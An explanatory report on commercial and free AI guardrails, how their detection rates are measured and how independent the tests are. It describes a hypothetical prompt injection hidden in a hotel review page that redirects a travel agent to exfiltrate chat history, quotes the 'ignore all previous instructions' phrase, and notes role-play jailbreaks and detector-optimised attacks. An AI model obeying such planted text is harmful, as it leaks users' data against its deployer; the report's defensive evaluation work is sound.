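# Independent evidence for off-the-shelf AI safety tools and guardrails

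## What are off-the-shelf AI safety tools, and what counts as independent evidence?

An off-the-shelf AI safety tool is software that an organisation can buy, download or switch on, rather than build, to make an AI system safer. Most of these tools are for systems that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and agents. Agents are assistants that can also take actions, such as searching the web, reading files and sending email. The deployer is the organisation that provides the AI system to its staff or customers. The vendor is whoever supplies the safety tool, whether it is sold, included in a cloud service or free.

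Off-the-shelf AI safety tools fall into two broad groups, guardrails and evaluation suites. A guardrail is software outside the main model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions the model is about to take, and can flag or block them. An evaluation suite is a packaged set of tests that a deployer runs to find out how a system behaves, usually before release. AI laboratories also run private safeguards around their own models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are a separate subject because, as Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point out in *BELLS-O*, a third party cannot install them in its own system.

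Deployers can rarely judge a guardrail by watching it run, because it raises no alarm when it misses a harmful message. They therefore rely on tests, and it matters a good deal who runs them. Schools and social services have been in a similar position for decades with the packaged programmes developers sell them, and have a longer record of outside testing.

### One message through a deployed assistant

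*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free guardrail toolkit from Meta and gives the example of a travel-planning agent. A customer asks the agent for a five-day beach trip under $2,000.

An input filter checks the request first. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a filter in Amazon's cloud service that checks the text against all of the deployer's policies at once, including any on harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. If the text breaks a policy, the customer gets a refusal that the deployer wrote in advance, and the exchange ends.

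The beach trip passes, so the model starts work and fetches a page of hotel reviews. Somebody has hidden a line of text on that page telling the model to forget its task, summarise the customer's chat history and send it to an outside web address. This is a prompt injection: instructions placed in a user's input or in content the model reads, meant to override the deployer's instructions. A detector that scans fetched pages can drop this one before the model reads it. If the detector misses it, the model may follow the hidden line, and a later check has to notice that an agent hired to plan a holiday is now summarising private conversations. In Meta's design that check halts the agent before the web request leaves. (The scenario illustrates the design. It is not a record of an attack that the toolkit stopped.)

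The output filter runs last and checks the finished answer. Amazon's service then returns the answer unchanged, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces the whole answer with a stock message.

Microsoft's Foundry cloud service uses a similar scheme, with four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool call and tool response checkpoints exist only for agents and are still in preview. Deployers also have to remember to cover them, because a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the new guardrail has no control for violent content at the tool checkpoints, Foundry does not scan tool traffic for violence.

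Even a complete set of checkpoints covers only the actions that pass through them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an action, and identifies which routes a control can check depending on where it is placed. Five routes cannot be checked from anywhere outside the core of the operating system, such as background processes that keep running after a tool call has finished and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. Most of these findings come from analysis of the designs; the test workload exercised four of the 15 routes.

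### What each kind of tool decides and returns

Content-moderation classifiers decide whether a text or image falls into a category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a free one, which returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. In the guide's example, the classifier gives a still from a war film a score of 0.86 for violence and flags it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so the developer decides whether to block the image. Qwen3Guard, an openly released family of classifiers, returns the type of harm and one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe). The middle label is meant to serve deployers with different standards for what counts as unsafe, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

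These are specialised guardrails, meaning models trained for safety detection. A deployer can also use a generalist supervisor, which is a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude prompted to judge whether a given text is harmful.

Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors look for attempts to subvert the model, rather than for harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model give an answer it would otherwise refuse. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns true or false for the user's prompt and for each accompanying document. Meta's PromptGuard 2, part of LlamaFirewall, looks for explicit tricks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Harmful requests don't always contain tricks, and harmless ones sometimes do. For example, a polite request for bomb-making instructions contains no trick, but a request for a cake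 recipe can contain an elaborate one. Testers have to decide whether to count the cake request as an attack, and a detector's error rate can depend heavily on that decision.

Programmable frameworks mostly supply the places where checks can run and leave the choice of checks to the deployer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five such places in its NeMo Guardrails library: user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and output. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, is similar. It provides scaffolding and the developer defines the rules, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running AI systems. Any test of a framework therefore covers a particular configuration and can't show whether the framework works in general.

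Cloud-provider filters, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Foundry guardrails, bundle several of these functions behind a settings page. Microsoft's filter can return the category, a severity level from safe to high, and whether it blocked the text. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* explains that Amazon's filter can also check any text without calling a model. Providers can change a filter after someone has tested it, so the test results may not apply to the version now running. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, and OpenAI warns that its own upgrades may require developers to recalibrate their thresholds.

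Evaluation suites score a system on a batch of test inputs or a sample of its real traffic, but make no decisions about live messages. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane scores both, measuring safety alongside qualities such as how accurately an agent calls its tools. A guardrail with a high miss rate lets harm through directly, while a poor suite does damage by making a system look safer than it is.

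### Detection rate, false-positive rate and the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a guardrail sorts messages. Suppose a tester sends one 100 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful messages that the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the tool flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages in the test. The share of flagged messages that are harmful does depend on that mix, and it can be very low where harmful messages are rare.

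Neither rate means much alone. A filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a message counts as flagged. That cut-off is the threshold. The same invented classifier might behave like this:

| Flag at or above | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% |
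| 0.8 | 55% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more of the harmful messages but also stops 15 more of the harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the deployment, and a children's tutoring service would probably need a different threshold from a tool for crime novelists. Improving both rates at once requires a better classifier, not just a new threshold.

Vendors often report one number that averages over all thresholds, which can hide large differences at the threshold a deployer would use. Meta's paper gives the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On English prompts, the first version of PromptGuard and the larger model of the second version scored almost the same, at 0.987 and 0.98. But with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts raise an alarm, the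 first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. Few deployers could tolerate many more false alarms than that, so the comparison at this threshold is the useful one. Both comparisons come from Meta's own private benchmark.

Filter settings can also be confusing. Microsoft's documentation labels Foundry's "low severity and above" setting the least restrictive, although it stops the most content. A deployer who relies on the label will move the threshold the wrong way.

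### Five questions about independence

An independent evaluation is a test designed, run and reported by people with no stake in the product's success. Most tests are partly independent, so it helps to consider each component of independence separately.

- Who chose the test? Whoever picks the attacks, the threshold and the rival products can favour a tool without falsifying anything.
- Who paid? A test is non-commissioned if the vendor of the tested product neither ordered it nor paid for it. A paid tester can be scrupulous, but still has a client to keep.
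- Who held the test items? A vendor that has them beforehand can train on them, perhaps by accident.
- Who could veto publication? If vendors can bury bad results, the public record fills up with good ones, and each of those may be perfectly accurate.
- Can others repeat it? Without the items, the settings and the product version, nobody can find the tester's mistakes.

Meta's figures for PromptGuard fail every criterion for independence. Meta chose the test, paid for it, held the items and could have withheld the results, and outsiders cannot rerun a private benchmark. The figures could still be accurate. *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 guardrails and generalist supervisors, is much more independent. No author works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The team built its main test sets itself, and other researchers can get the code and apply for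 the data. No vendor appears to have been able to block publication.

The last question conflicts with the third, because publishing the items lets others repeat the test but also lets vendors train on them. Sharing the items only with people who apply is a compromise, which Waibl and colleagues chose partly because some items contain harmful text.

An independent test can still be flawed. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful items and ranked first by a wide margin. The researchers doubted this result because another Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. After they had those items paraphrased, the model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

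### What each kind of evidence can establish

A vendor's figure shows that the tool reached a certain score on items and at a threshold the vendor chose. Even an honest figure can make the tool look better than it is. The Qwen report gives the largest Qwen3Guard model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English sets of prompts, the best in its table. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right.) The model has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The average uses whichever mode did better on each set, as the report discloses under the table. But a deployer can't switch modes according to which benchmark a customer's prompts resemble. In the same table, the model averages 86.2 using only strict mode and 86.3 using only loose mode, both slightly behind the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard. The lead does look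 real on English answers rather than prompts, where the mid-sized model averages 83.6 in strict mode alone, against 79.9 for the best competitor.

Vendor figures also go out of date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated June 2026 but reports tests from the model's release in September 2024, and it notes that these tests exclude newer datasets and models.

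A public benchmark is better evidence because anyone can rerun it and catch a flattering choice of the kind just described. But the vendor may have trained on the test items, and the benchmark reflects its makers' view of what counts as harmful. Switching the largest Qwen3Guard model from its strict setting to its loose one lowers its score by 15 points on one public benchmark and raises it by 14 on another, so these benchmarks partly measure agreement with the people who labelled them. Some of the best-known benchmarks were also not designed for guardrails. Waibl and colleagues note that HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether an attack succeeds against the main model, not whether a filter detects it.

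Using test items that the vendor has never had removes most of the worry that the tool was trained on them. A good score then shows that the tool can handle new examples of whatever the tester thought to include. Meta's private benchmark partly meets this standard, since the team built it from different datasets than the training data, but Meta held both.

All of these use a fixed list of items, whereas a real attacker who gets blocked will reword the prompt and try again. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that attackers can get past classifier guardrails with prompts optimised against the particular detector in use. Testing for this requires an attacker who adapts. A successful attack proves that the tool can be beaten with that much effort, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the tool would withstand a different attacker. Toyoda and colleagues know of only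 one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, a control that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The monitor withstood the attack, but the test used only one attack template.

The strongest evidence would be a measured reduction in harm in real use, and a detection rate is a poor substitute for it. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and would refuse 90 of them without a filter. If the filter flags 80 requests, and the model would have refused 75 of those anyway, the filter prevents five harmful answers. Some of the users who sent those five requests may simply reword them or go elsewhere. Measuring the real effect would require comparing similar deployments, or similar slices of traffic, with and without the tool, and counting what went wrong in each. *BELLS-O* does not attempt this and lists real deployment traffic among the things it did not evaluate.

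## How do these tools spread, and why does adoption not wait for evidence?

A deployer can run a guardrail without seeing any test of it, and sometimes without choosing to use it. They may get it as a cloud default, a free download or part of a larger security contract, find it in a directory, or adopt it to satisfy a compliance checklist. None of these routes requires anyone to show first that the tool reduces harm.

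### Routes to the deployer

Microsoft's Azure cloud, through which companies rent OpenAI's models, turns on filters by default for every model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the filters check prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and block anything they rate as medium severity or higher. A separate check looks for jailbreaks in the user's prompt. The defaults for text models don't check for instructions hidden in documents, so they would not cover an attack like the one in the travel agent's hotel reviews. Microsoft trained and tested the four text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. It tells customers to do their own testing in all cases, but those who don't still get the filters. Similar defaults cover models that customers rent through serverless connections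 from Microsoft's wider catalogue, although, according to Microsoft's *Model catalog content safety*, filtering is unavailable for some types of model.

Developers can download free classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and the Qwen3Guard family, and add them to a product without signing a contract or involving a purchasing department, but then nobody has promised to maintain them. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory last updated in November 2026, lists 17 tools, five of them at least partly open source. The maintainers of one, LLM Guard, archived it in July 2026 and announced that they had stopped developing it. Another, Vigil, received its last code update in January 2024. Copies already installed in products can keep running, but they now face attacks invented since the last updates.

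Other guardrails come bundled with security products that a company already buys. In September 2025 F5, which sells software and equipment for managing and securing application traffic, agreed to buy the guardrail start-up CalypsoAI for $180 million in cash. The price was more than four times the funding CalypsoAI had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). F5 planned to build the start-up's functions into its existing platform, as Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* reported. Five days after F5's announcement, the firewall maker Check Point announced a deal for Lakera, another guardrail start-up, whose detector screens prompts and answers for attacks and data leaks. Check Point says it protects over 100,000 organisations, most of which presumably chose it for other reasons and can now get a guardrail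 from the same supplier.

These two deals were part of a wider pattern. Agent Security Index marks six of its 17 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company, including Prompt Security, which SentinelOne has built into its own security platform. Fortinet took a slightly different path and, in October 2026, announced a cloud version of its guardrails for customers who already use its firewalls. Buyers seem to like the arrangement. In Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), a survey of security and IT staff, 37% said their main plan for AI security was to consolidate around platform vendors they already used. Another 20% planned to invest in specialised tools, and 18% were taking a wait-and-see approach. (Check Point sells such a platform.)

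An acquisition also gives the start-up's own figures a much larger audience. Check Point (2025) said Lakera's platform had detection rates above 98% and false-positive rates below 0.5%, but cited no test, set of attacks or threshold. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* repeated the figures and said the product "has been shown to" reach them. A reader could easily take that wording to mean the figures came from an outside test.

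Companies that do compare tools often start with a directory or an analyst's list, which can be carefully compiled and still contain no evidence of how well the tools perform. Agent Security Index takes no payment for rankings and checks each entry against the vendor's site, the code repository or another public source. These checks establish what the vendor offers, and perhaps that the product exists. All 17 entries are labeled "Lab: pending". Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst report on AI governance products, compares 23 offers and lists 46, using public documents from primary sources. Frontier says the report is neither a ranked shortlist nor a certification, but buyers may still take inclusion as an endorsement.

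Compliance mapping pairs items in a public framework with features of a product. The usual frameworks are the risk lists of OWASP, a software security foundation; the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency; and the EU AI Act. F5, for example, now lists ready-made guardrails for "EU AI Act alignment" alongside others for payment-card and health data. When it bought CalypsoAI, F5 promoted audit logs that "make it easier to meet GDPR/EU AI Act requirements", as quoted in SMEStreet's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI to Bring Advanced AI Guardrails to Large Enterprises*.

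Even an accurate mapping doesn't show how well the feature works. Either version of Meta's PromptGuard would fill the row marked "prompt injection", although the first caught far fewer attacks than the second in Meta's own test. Similarly, Frontier says that NIST's frameworks guide how an organisation manages risk but don't establish that any particular product enforces anything. It adds that an ordinary output filter covers only part of OWASP's list of risks for agents, which includes the misuse of tools.

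### How many organisations run guardrails?

No sound figure exists for how many organisations use guardrails. Download counts for free classifiers don't provide one, because one download can serve a hundred products or none. The most detailed survey is one that Cybersecurity Insiders, a research company, ran in early 2026 with Check Point's support. The company asked 1,042 people in its online community of security professionals whether their organisations had "runtime controls that inspect and enforce policy on LLM inputs and outputs" in real time. Of those who answered, 17% had such controls broadly deployed or as a company standard. Check Point places the other 83% at "earlier stages", but that group includes organisations with partial deployment, so the share running at least one guardrail must be higher than 17%.

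Figures from other surveys range from 6% to 64%, mostly because they measured different things. The table compares Check Point's figure with those in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025), the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) and the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026).

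| Source | Who answered | What they said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT staff; a guardrail vendor supported the survey | Real-time controls on model inputs and outputs, broadly deployed or standard | 17% |
| Darktrace | Participants in countries including the US, UK and Brazil; a security vendor published the survey | "Prompt filtering or other input/output controls" | 34% |
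| BetaNews | Just over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU; the technology company SandboxAQ published the survey | A comprehensive, "AI-native" security strategy | 6% |
| UK government | UK businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it | Cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI | 24% |
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, officials and academics in 92 countries | A process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment | 64% |

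Only the first two rows are about guardrails. Their figures may not conflict, since Darktrace's includes organisations that filter a single application. A reasonable guess is that around a third of organisations with security staff knowingly filter some model traffic, and that perhaps half of those do so widely. The surveys could miss many organisations that have a filter without knowing it, since any company that rents a model through Azure has one whether or not its security team is aware of it.

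They could also be too high, because people who join a security community and answer questions about AI probably work for organisations that take the subject more seriously than most. Cybersecurity Insiders gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but this accounts only for chance, not for who chose to answer. The sponsors' interests probably bias the figures downward, since a company that sells guardrails benefits from a finding that most organisations lack them.

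The gap between the UK government's 24% and the World Economic Forum's 64% shows how much the sample matters. The UK survey aims to represent all businesses, including very small ones. Of these, 31% were using or considering AI, and 24% of that group had any practices for managing AI's cyber risks, which works out to about 7% of UK businesses. More than two-thirds of the Forum's respondents were chief executives, security chiefs or other top executives. The surveys' wording also differs, and an organisation can have a process for assessing AI tools without having a guardrail.

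Having a control doesn't always mean being able to block attacks with it. In Check Point's survey, 13% of respondents said their security tools could block malicious prompts to AI services in real time, 26% said their tools could only detect them and raise an alert, and 49% said they could do neither. Only 5% said they could reliably block unsafe outputs. These figures are self-reported, and a team that has never measured its detection rate can't really know whether it blocks attacks reliably.

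There is even less information on what buyers ask of vendors. In the same survey, 46% of organisations had no structured security assessment for AI vendors, and 56% either did no formal security testing of their AI applications or tested them only ad hoc. The UK government found that 15% of all businesses, and 48% of large ones, reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers. The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year, and that 40% now review their tools periodically. None of these figures measures how many buyers ask a guardrail vendor for a detection rate, or how many ask for one measured independently.

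Vendors also have some influence over the questions. NSS Labs (2026), a security-testing company, announced a paper of questions that every buyer of AI security tools should be able to answer. It developed the paper with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails. Their involvement may have improved the technical content, but vendors have little reason to suggest questions that would make their own products look bad.

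### Why buyers do not wait

These tools spread partly because nobody makes a separate decision to adopt them. Leaving a default filter on takes no effort, and a company renewing a contract with its firewall supplier is mainly comparing firewalls. This explains a lot of adoption without assuming that buyers are irrational. It doesn't explain why evidence is still lacking afterwards, or why companies that deliberately choose a guardrail don't insist on seeing evidence first.

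In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described how good products can disappear from a market when their sellers can't prove that they are good. Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound and half are lemons. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a sound car and $4,000 for a lemon, but they can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $7,000. Owners who know their cars are sound and want at least $8,000 withdraw them. Buyers realise that only lemons remain and cut their offer to $4,000.

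Akerlof's buyer discovers the lemon when it breaks down, but the quality of some products and services is hard to judge even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) called these "credence goods" and included repairs that may not have been necessary. Guardrails resemble credence goods only in that their misses usually go unnoticed. Deployers soon hear about false alarms, because users complain. In December 2025, for example, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum about Azure filters that were blocking inputs. Varshney (2025), a moderator there, replied that the defaults "can sometimes block legitimate inputs" and explained how to create a custom filter with different severity levels. Attacks that the filter missed would have produced no such complaint, so the feedback deployers receive will tend to push them towards looser settings.

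Akerlof's model fits the rest of this market less well. It predicts that buyers who can't judge quality will hold back, but Netskope's *AI Security Report* (2026) found that 90% of respondents had increased their AI security budgets that year. (Netskope sells security products, and 29% of respondents felt less secure than a year earlier.) Default filters and free classifiers also have no separate price that could fall. And Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas a guardrail vendor may not know how well its product will perform against next month's attacks. His argument still implies that a deployer can learn little about detection from a high price, such as the $180 million for CalypsoAI.

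A guardrail's quality also stays hidden partly because deployers choose not to test it. Before paying for one, a deployer can send it a few hundred known attacks and ordinary messages and count the mistakes. This would expose a very bad guardrail, though it wouldn't show how the tool handles unfamiliar attacks. Most organisations in Check Point's survey don't have a formal testing process even for their own AI applications, so expense and lack of skill probably do as much to keep quality hidden as anything inherent in the product.

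A second explanation is that companies need something to show auditors. An auditor who asks whether a company controls the inputs to its AI system can record that it does after seeing a filter and its logs. Finding out whether the filter works is harder. Vendors market their products to meet this need. F5 advertises its audit logs, and NSS Labs describes guardrails as controls that enforce policy, protect data and "produce audit evidence". Some companies also appear to write policies that they don't enforce. In Check Point's survey, 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies, but only 14% had policies that they actively enforced and audited.

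This is suggestive, but neither F5's advertising nor the survey includes an example of an auditor accepting a filter without asking how well it performs. Compliance also can't be a strong motive everywhere, because three-quarters of the UK businesses using or considering AI have no practices for managing its cyber risks. The explanation seems most plausible for banks, hospitals and other organisations that auditors already visit. A filter's log is also useful even when the filter lets an attack through. If an agent leaks a customer's records, a complete log helps investigators work out what happened.

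Organisations may also copy each other. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field become more alike because regulators push them in the same direction, their staff have similar professional training, and they imitate organisations that look successful when they are unsure what works. Guardrails seem likely to spread through imitation, since uncertainty about them is high and using them is respectable.

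The available cases only weakly support the idea that adoption spreads by imitation. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) reports 26 uses of "guardrails" close to "AI" in 90 days of filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and treats this as a fashion. But 26 is a small number for so large a collection, and without a count from an earlier period it can't show growth. Companies may also use the word loosely. ICICI Bank, one of the examples, used it for restrictions on where staff may use AI, human oversight and controls on access to data, rather than for filtering software. The F5 and Check Point deals came close enough together to suggest imitation among vendors, but both companies may have been responding to the same customer demand. Showing that deployers copy each other would require data on when each one adopted and whom it was watching.

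Copying other organisations' choice of tool is reasonable if the first adopters tested it properly, but not if everyone assumes that somebody else did. Nearly half of organisations in Check Point's survey lack any structured assessment of AI vendors, so a long list of customers is weak evidence that a product works.

The last explanation has better support. To blame a guardrail for a missed attack, a deployer must notice the harm, find the message that caused it and establish that the guardrail scanned it and let it through. Many organisations would fail at the first step. In Check Point's survey, 24% suspected an AI-related security incident that they couldn't confirm, and 44% couldn't trace sensitive data through their AI systems. Netskope found that 91% of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted. Even a deployer that knows the cause can blame the model, the employee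 who gave the agent too much access, or the attacker.

However, some 54% of the organisations in Check Point's survey had confirmed at least one incident. The most common kinds were staff using unapproved AI tools and outsiders using AI-generated material in attacks such as phishing. A filter around the deployer's own chatbot could not have stopped most of those, so even a confirmed incident is often no evidence of how well the guardrail works. Both sponsors also sell products marketed as improving visibility, so they have a reason to emphasise how little their customers can see.

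The cases suggest that most early adoption happens because the tools are convenient, and that evidence doesn't arrive later because users don't see what the tools miss. Audit pressure probably matters in regulated industries. Imitation is also a plausible cause, but it has hardly been tested.

### The case for adopting early

Early adoption can still be defended, first because the AI systems are already running. In Check Point's survey, 70% of organisations had generative AI in production and 64% had agents in at least a pilot. Netskope reports that agents have permission to write to email in 40% of organisations and to code repositories in 25%. Waiting for a good independent trial means running those systems unfiltered in the meantime, and the vendor may have replaced the tested version by the time the results come out. The tools also often cost little money. Azure's filters are on by default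 and several classifiers are free, though some products, such as Cloudflare's detection features for enterprise customers, are paid add-ons.

So the defender only needs to show that a filter is better than nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free filter prevents five harmful answers a month, each of which would have cost the deployer £1,000, and wrongly blocks 50 harmless messages, each of which costs £5 in annoyance and staff time. The filter saves £5,000 a month and costs £250. The deployer would still come out ahead if either count were wrong by a factor of ten. Demanding a trial before switching the filter on would be too cautious.

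If each wrongly blocked message costs £200, however, the same filter loses £5,000 a month. That cost is realistic for some services. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Azure's default threshold lets this message through, but a stricter setting would block it. On a support line, that would turn away the people the service exists to help. The argument for early adoption therefore holds only if false alarms cost little and the deployer knows at least roughly how often they occur.

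It also assumes that people keep using the filtered system. In Check Point's survey, 42% of organisations said that employees bypass AI security controls when the controls slow them down. When an employee moves a confidential document from the company's assistant to a personal chatbot account, none of the company's guardrails apply. If a filter annoys enough employees into doing this, the company could be worse off than with no filter.

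The most important condition for a filter to be better than nothing is probably that the deployer doesn't relax other restrictions. For example, an agent might be able to read the web but not send email. Prompt injections may confuse it, but they can't make it email anyone's records to a stranger. The company then installs a detector that stops 80% of injections and, feeling safer, lets the agent send email. If 100 attacks arrive in a year, 20 get through, and each can now try to leak data by email. Although the detector works as advertised, the company is more exposed than when it had no detector and the agent couldn't send email.

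The defence is strongest for a system that is already live and has limited permissions, where the filter's mistakes have minor consequences and the deployer can easily change or remove the filter. It applies well to a consumer chatbot with a free or default content filter, but poorly to an agent with broad access to company systems, especially if the deployer granted that access because a guardrail was in place. In Check Point's survey, 12% of organisations had given agents privileged access to core systems.

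Early adoption also makes these tools harder to evaluate later. Once a provider switches a filter on for every customer, few unfiltered deployments remain for comparison, and those belong to customers who had some reason to turn it off. The provider could still learn a great deal by introducing each new version to a random part of its traffic first and counting what goes wrong in each part. A deployer that receives the filter by default cannot run that comparison across customers.

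## Who tests the tools, and how independent are the testers?

Most published comparisons of guardrails come from companies that sell one. Two commercial laboratories announced independent tests in the spring of 2026, but neither appears to have published guardrail scores by December. The most independent completed tests come from public bodies and non-profits.

### Vendors that test their rivals

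When a vendor reports its own model's scores, as Meta did for PromptGuard, readers can see that the claim is the vendor's. A vendor that compares its product with rivals also chooses the attacks, the rivals and the settings, though the comparison looks more like an outside test. Guardrails AI, which supplies guardrails, published an index in 2025 comparing 24 tools in six categories, and its own products rank first in most categories. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Lakera Guard. DKnownAI Guard came first, detecting 96.5% of the harmful items and letting 90.4% of the harmless ones through. The paper's authors all work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, and they describe the other three tools as "competing products".

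Several vendors can each win their own comparison without cheating. A company that worries about hidden instructions in documents will train its detector on them and fill its test with them. A rival that worries about something else will do badly on that test and well on its own. Vendors can also choose not to publish a comparison they lose, or change it until they win.

Pooling different kinds of item can have the same effect. Li and colleagues tested detection of both attacks on an agent, such as injected instructions, and requests for harmful content, such as hate speech. Amazon's and Microsoft's services have separate checks for these, which the customer switches on and adjusts. If one check is off or set loosely, the service will miss many items of that kind, and its overall detection rate will fall for a reason the customer could fix in the settings.

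DeepKeep (2026), another vendor, announced that its detector had beaten Meta's Llama Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo at finding prompt injections and personal data in several languages. The company translated public sets of prompts into 12 more languages and reported F1 scores approaching 0.98 for prompt injection. But NeMo Guardrails is a framework, so its score depends on which checks DeepKeep chose to run in it. Both rivals are also free, whereas a company considering DeepKeep would probably be comparing it with other paid products. White Circle, which also sells protection for AI systems, publishes a ranking called CircleGuardBench that combines accuracy and speed in one score, so a deployer that cares little about speed would need a different ranking.

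Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more useful study in 2025, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* The researchers set the filters on three large cloud platforms to their strictest settings, sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts, and counted how many were blocked. Many of the false alarms were requests to review computer code. Many of the jailbreaks that got past the input filters were framed as role-play.

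Palo Alto's guardrail, Prisma AIRS, competes with the platforms' built-in filters, so the company gains if customers decide those filters aren't enough. It also didn't name the three platforms, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between them. The kinds of error it found are still useful to anyone who runs a filter, and they are harder to slant than a ranking. A deployer whose staff write software can send its filter fifty code-review requests and see whether it has the same problem.

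### Two laboratories with plans and no guardrail scores

SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, both based in Austin, Texas, are companies that test security products. SecureIQLab (2026) announced a guardrail test in March 2026 and promised results before the Black Hat security conference that summer. NSS Labs published its own method in April. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in the register of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), gives the test's publication date as 20 July 2026. Neither laboratory appears to have published results for individual guardrails by December 2026, so only their methods can be judged.

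SecureIQLab's method is the easier one to examine. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out 32 scenarios. Eight cover the model's inputs, 13 cover its outputs, three cover retrieved documents, and eight check for false alarms.

The testers first build one or more applications around a language model and stock them with synthetic company documents. They also plant marker strings that make leaks easy to spot in the answers. They install each product with its vendor's recommended settings and confirm that it intercepts some simple attacks. They then run the full set of attacks several times, using automated scripts for consistency and human testers to devise attacks the scripts don't include.

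The false-alarm scenarios are well chosen. They include security training material that discusses prompt injection without attempting it, a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, order numbers that look a little like passwords, and long contracts that a crude filter might mistake for an attempt to overload the system. False alarms like these would annoy office staff, and a test containing only attacks would never reveal them.

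Using the recommended settings is also reasonable, since many deployers never change them. But this tests each product at only one threshold, so the results partly reflect the vendors' choice of defaults.

Some scenarios test things that a text filter isn't meant to do. One floods the system with requests to see whether the product limits their rate. Another checks whether database queries written by the model are made safe before they run, which is normally the job of the deployer's own application. Buyers therefore need the results for each scenario, because weak rate limiting could lower the total score of a product that detects prompt injection very well.

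The scoring also penalises products that block attacks without logging them, which some buyers won't mind. A product gets full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a log, 25% for logging it but letting it through, and nothing otherwise. In an invented example, two products each face 100 attacks. The first blocks and logs 60 and misses the rest entirely, so it scores 60%. The second blocks 70 but logs nothing, so it scores 52.5%. The first scores higher although it lets ten more attacks through. SecureIQLab defends the penalty by arguing that security teams can't investigate attacks that were blocked without a log. That's a fair point for a bank with investigators, but a small company that never reads its logs would be better off with the second product.

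SecureIQLab's choice of products matters more than any of this. It considered 18, including F5's guardrails, Check Point's Lakera, SentinelOne's Prompt Security, DeepKeep, Prisma AIRS and Google's Model Armor. It left out Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's filters and free classifiers such as Llama Guard, tools that many deployers get by default or download without comparing alternatives. It also left out standalone firewalls for agents, though one scenario checks whether a manipulated model can trigger unsafe actions. Even complete results would therefore have covered mainly products that buyers choose deliberately.

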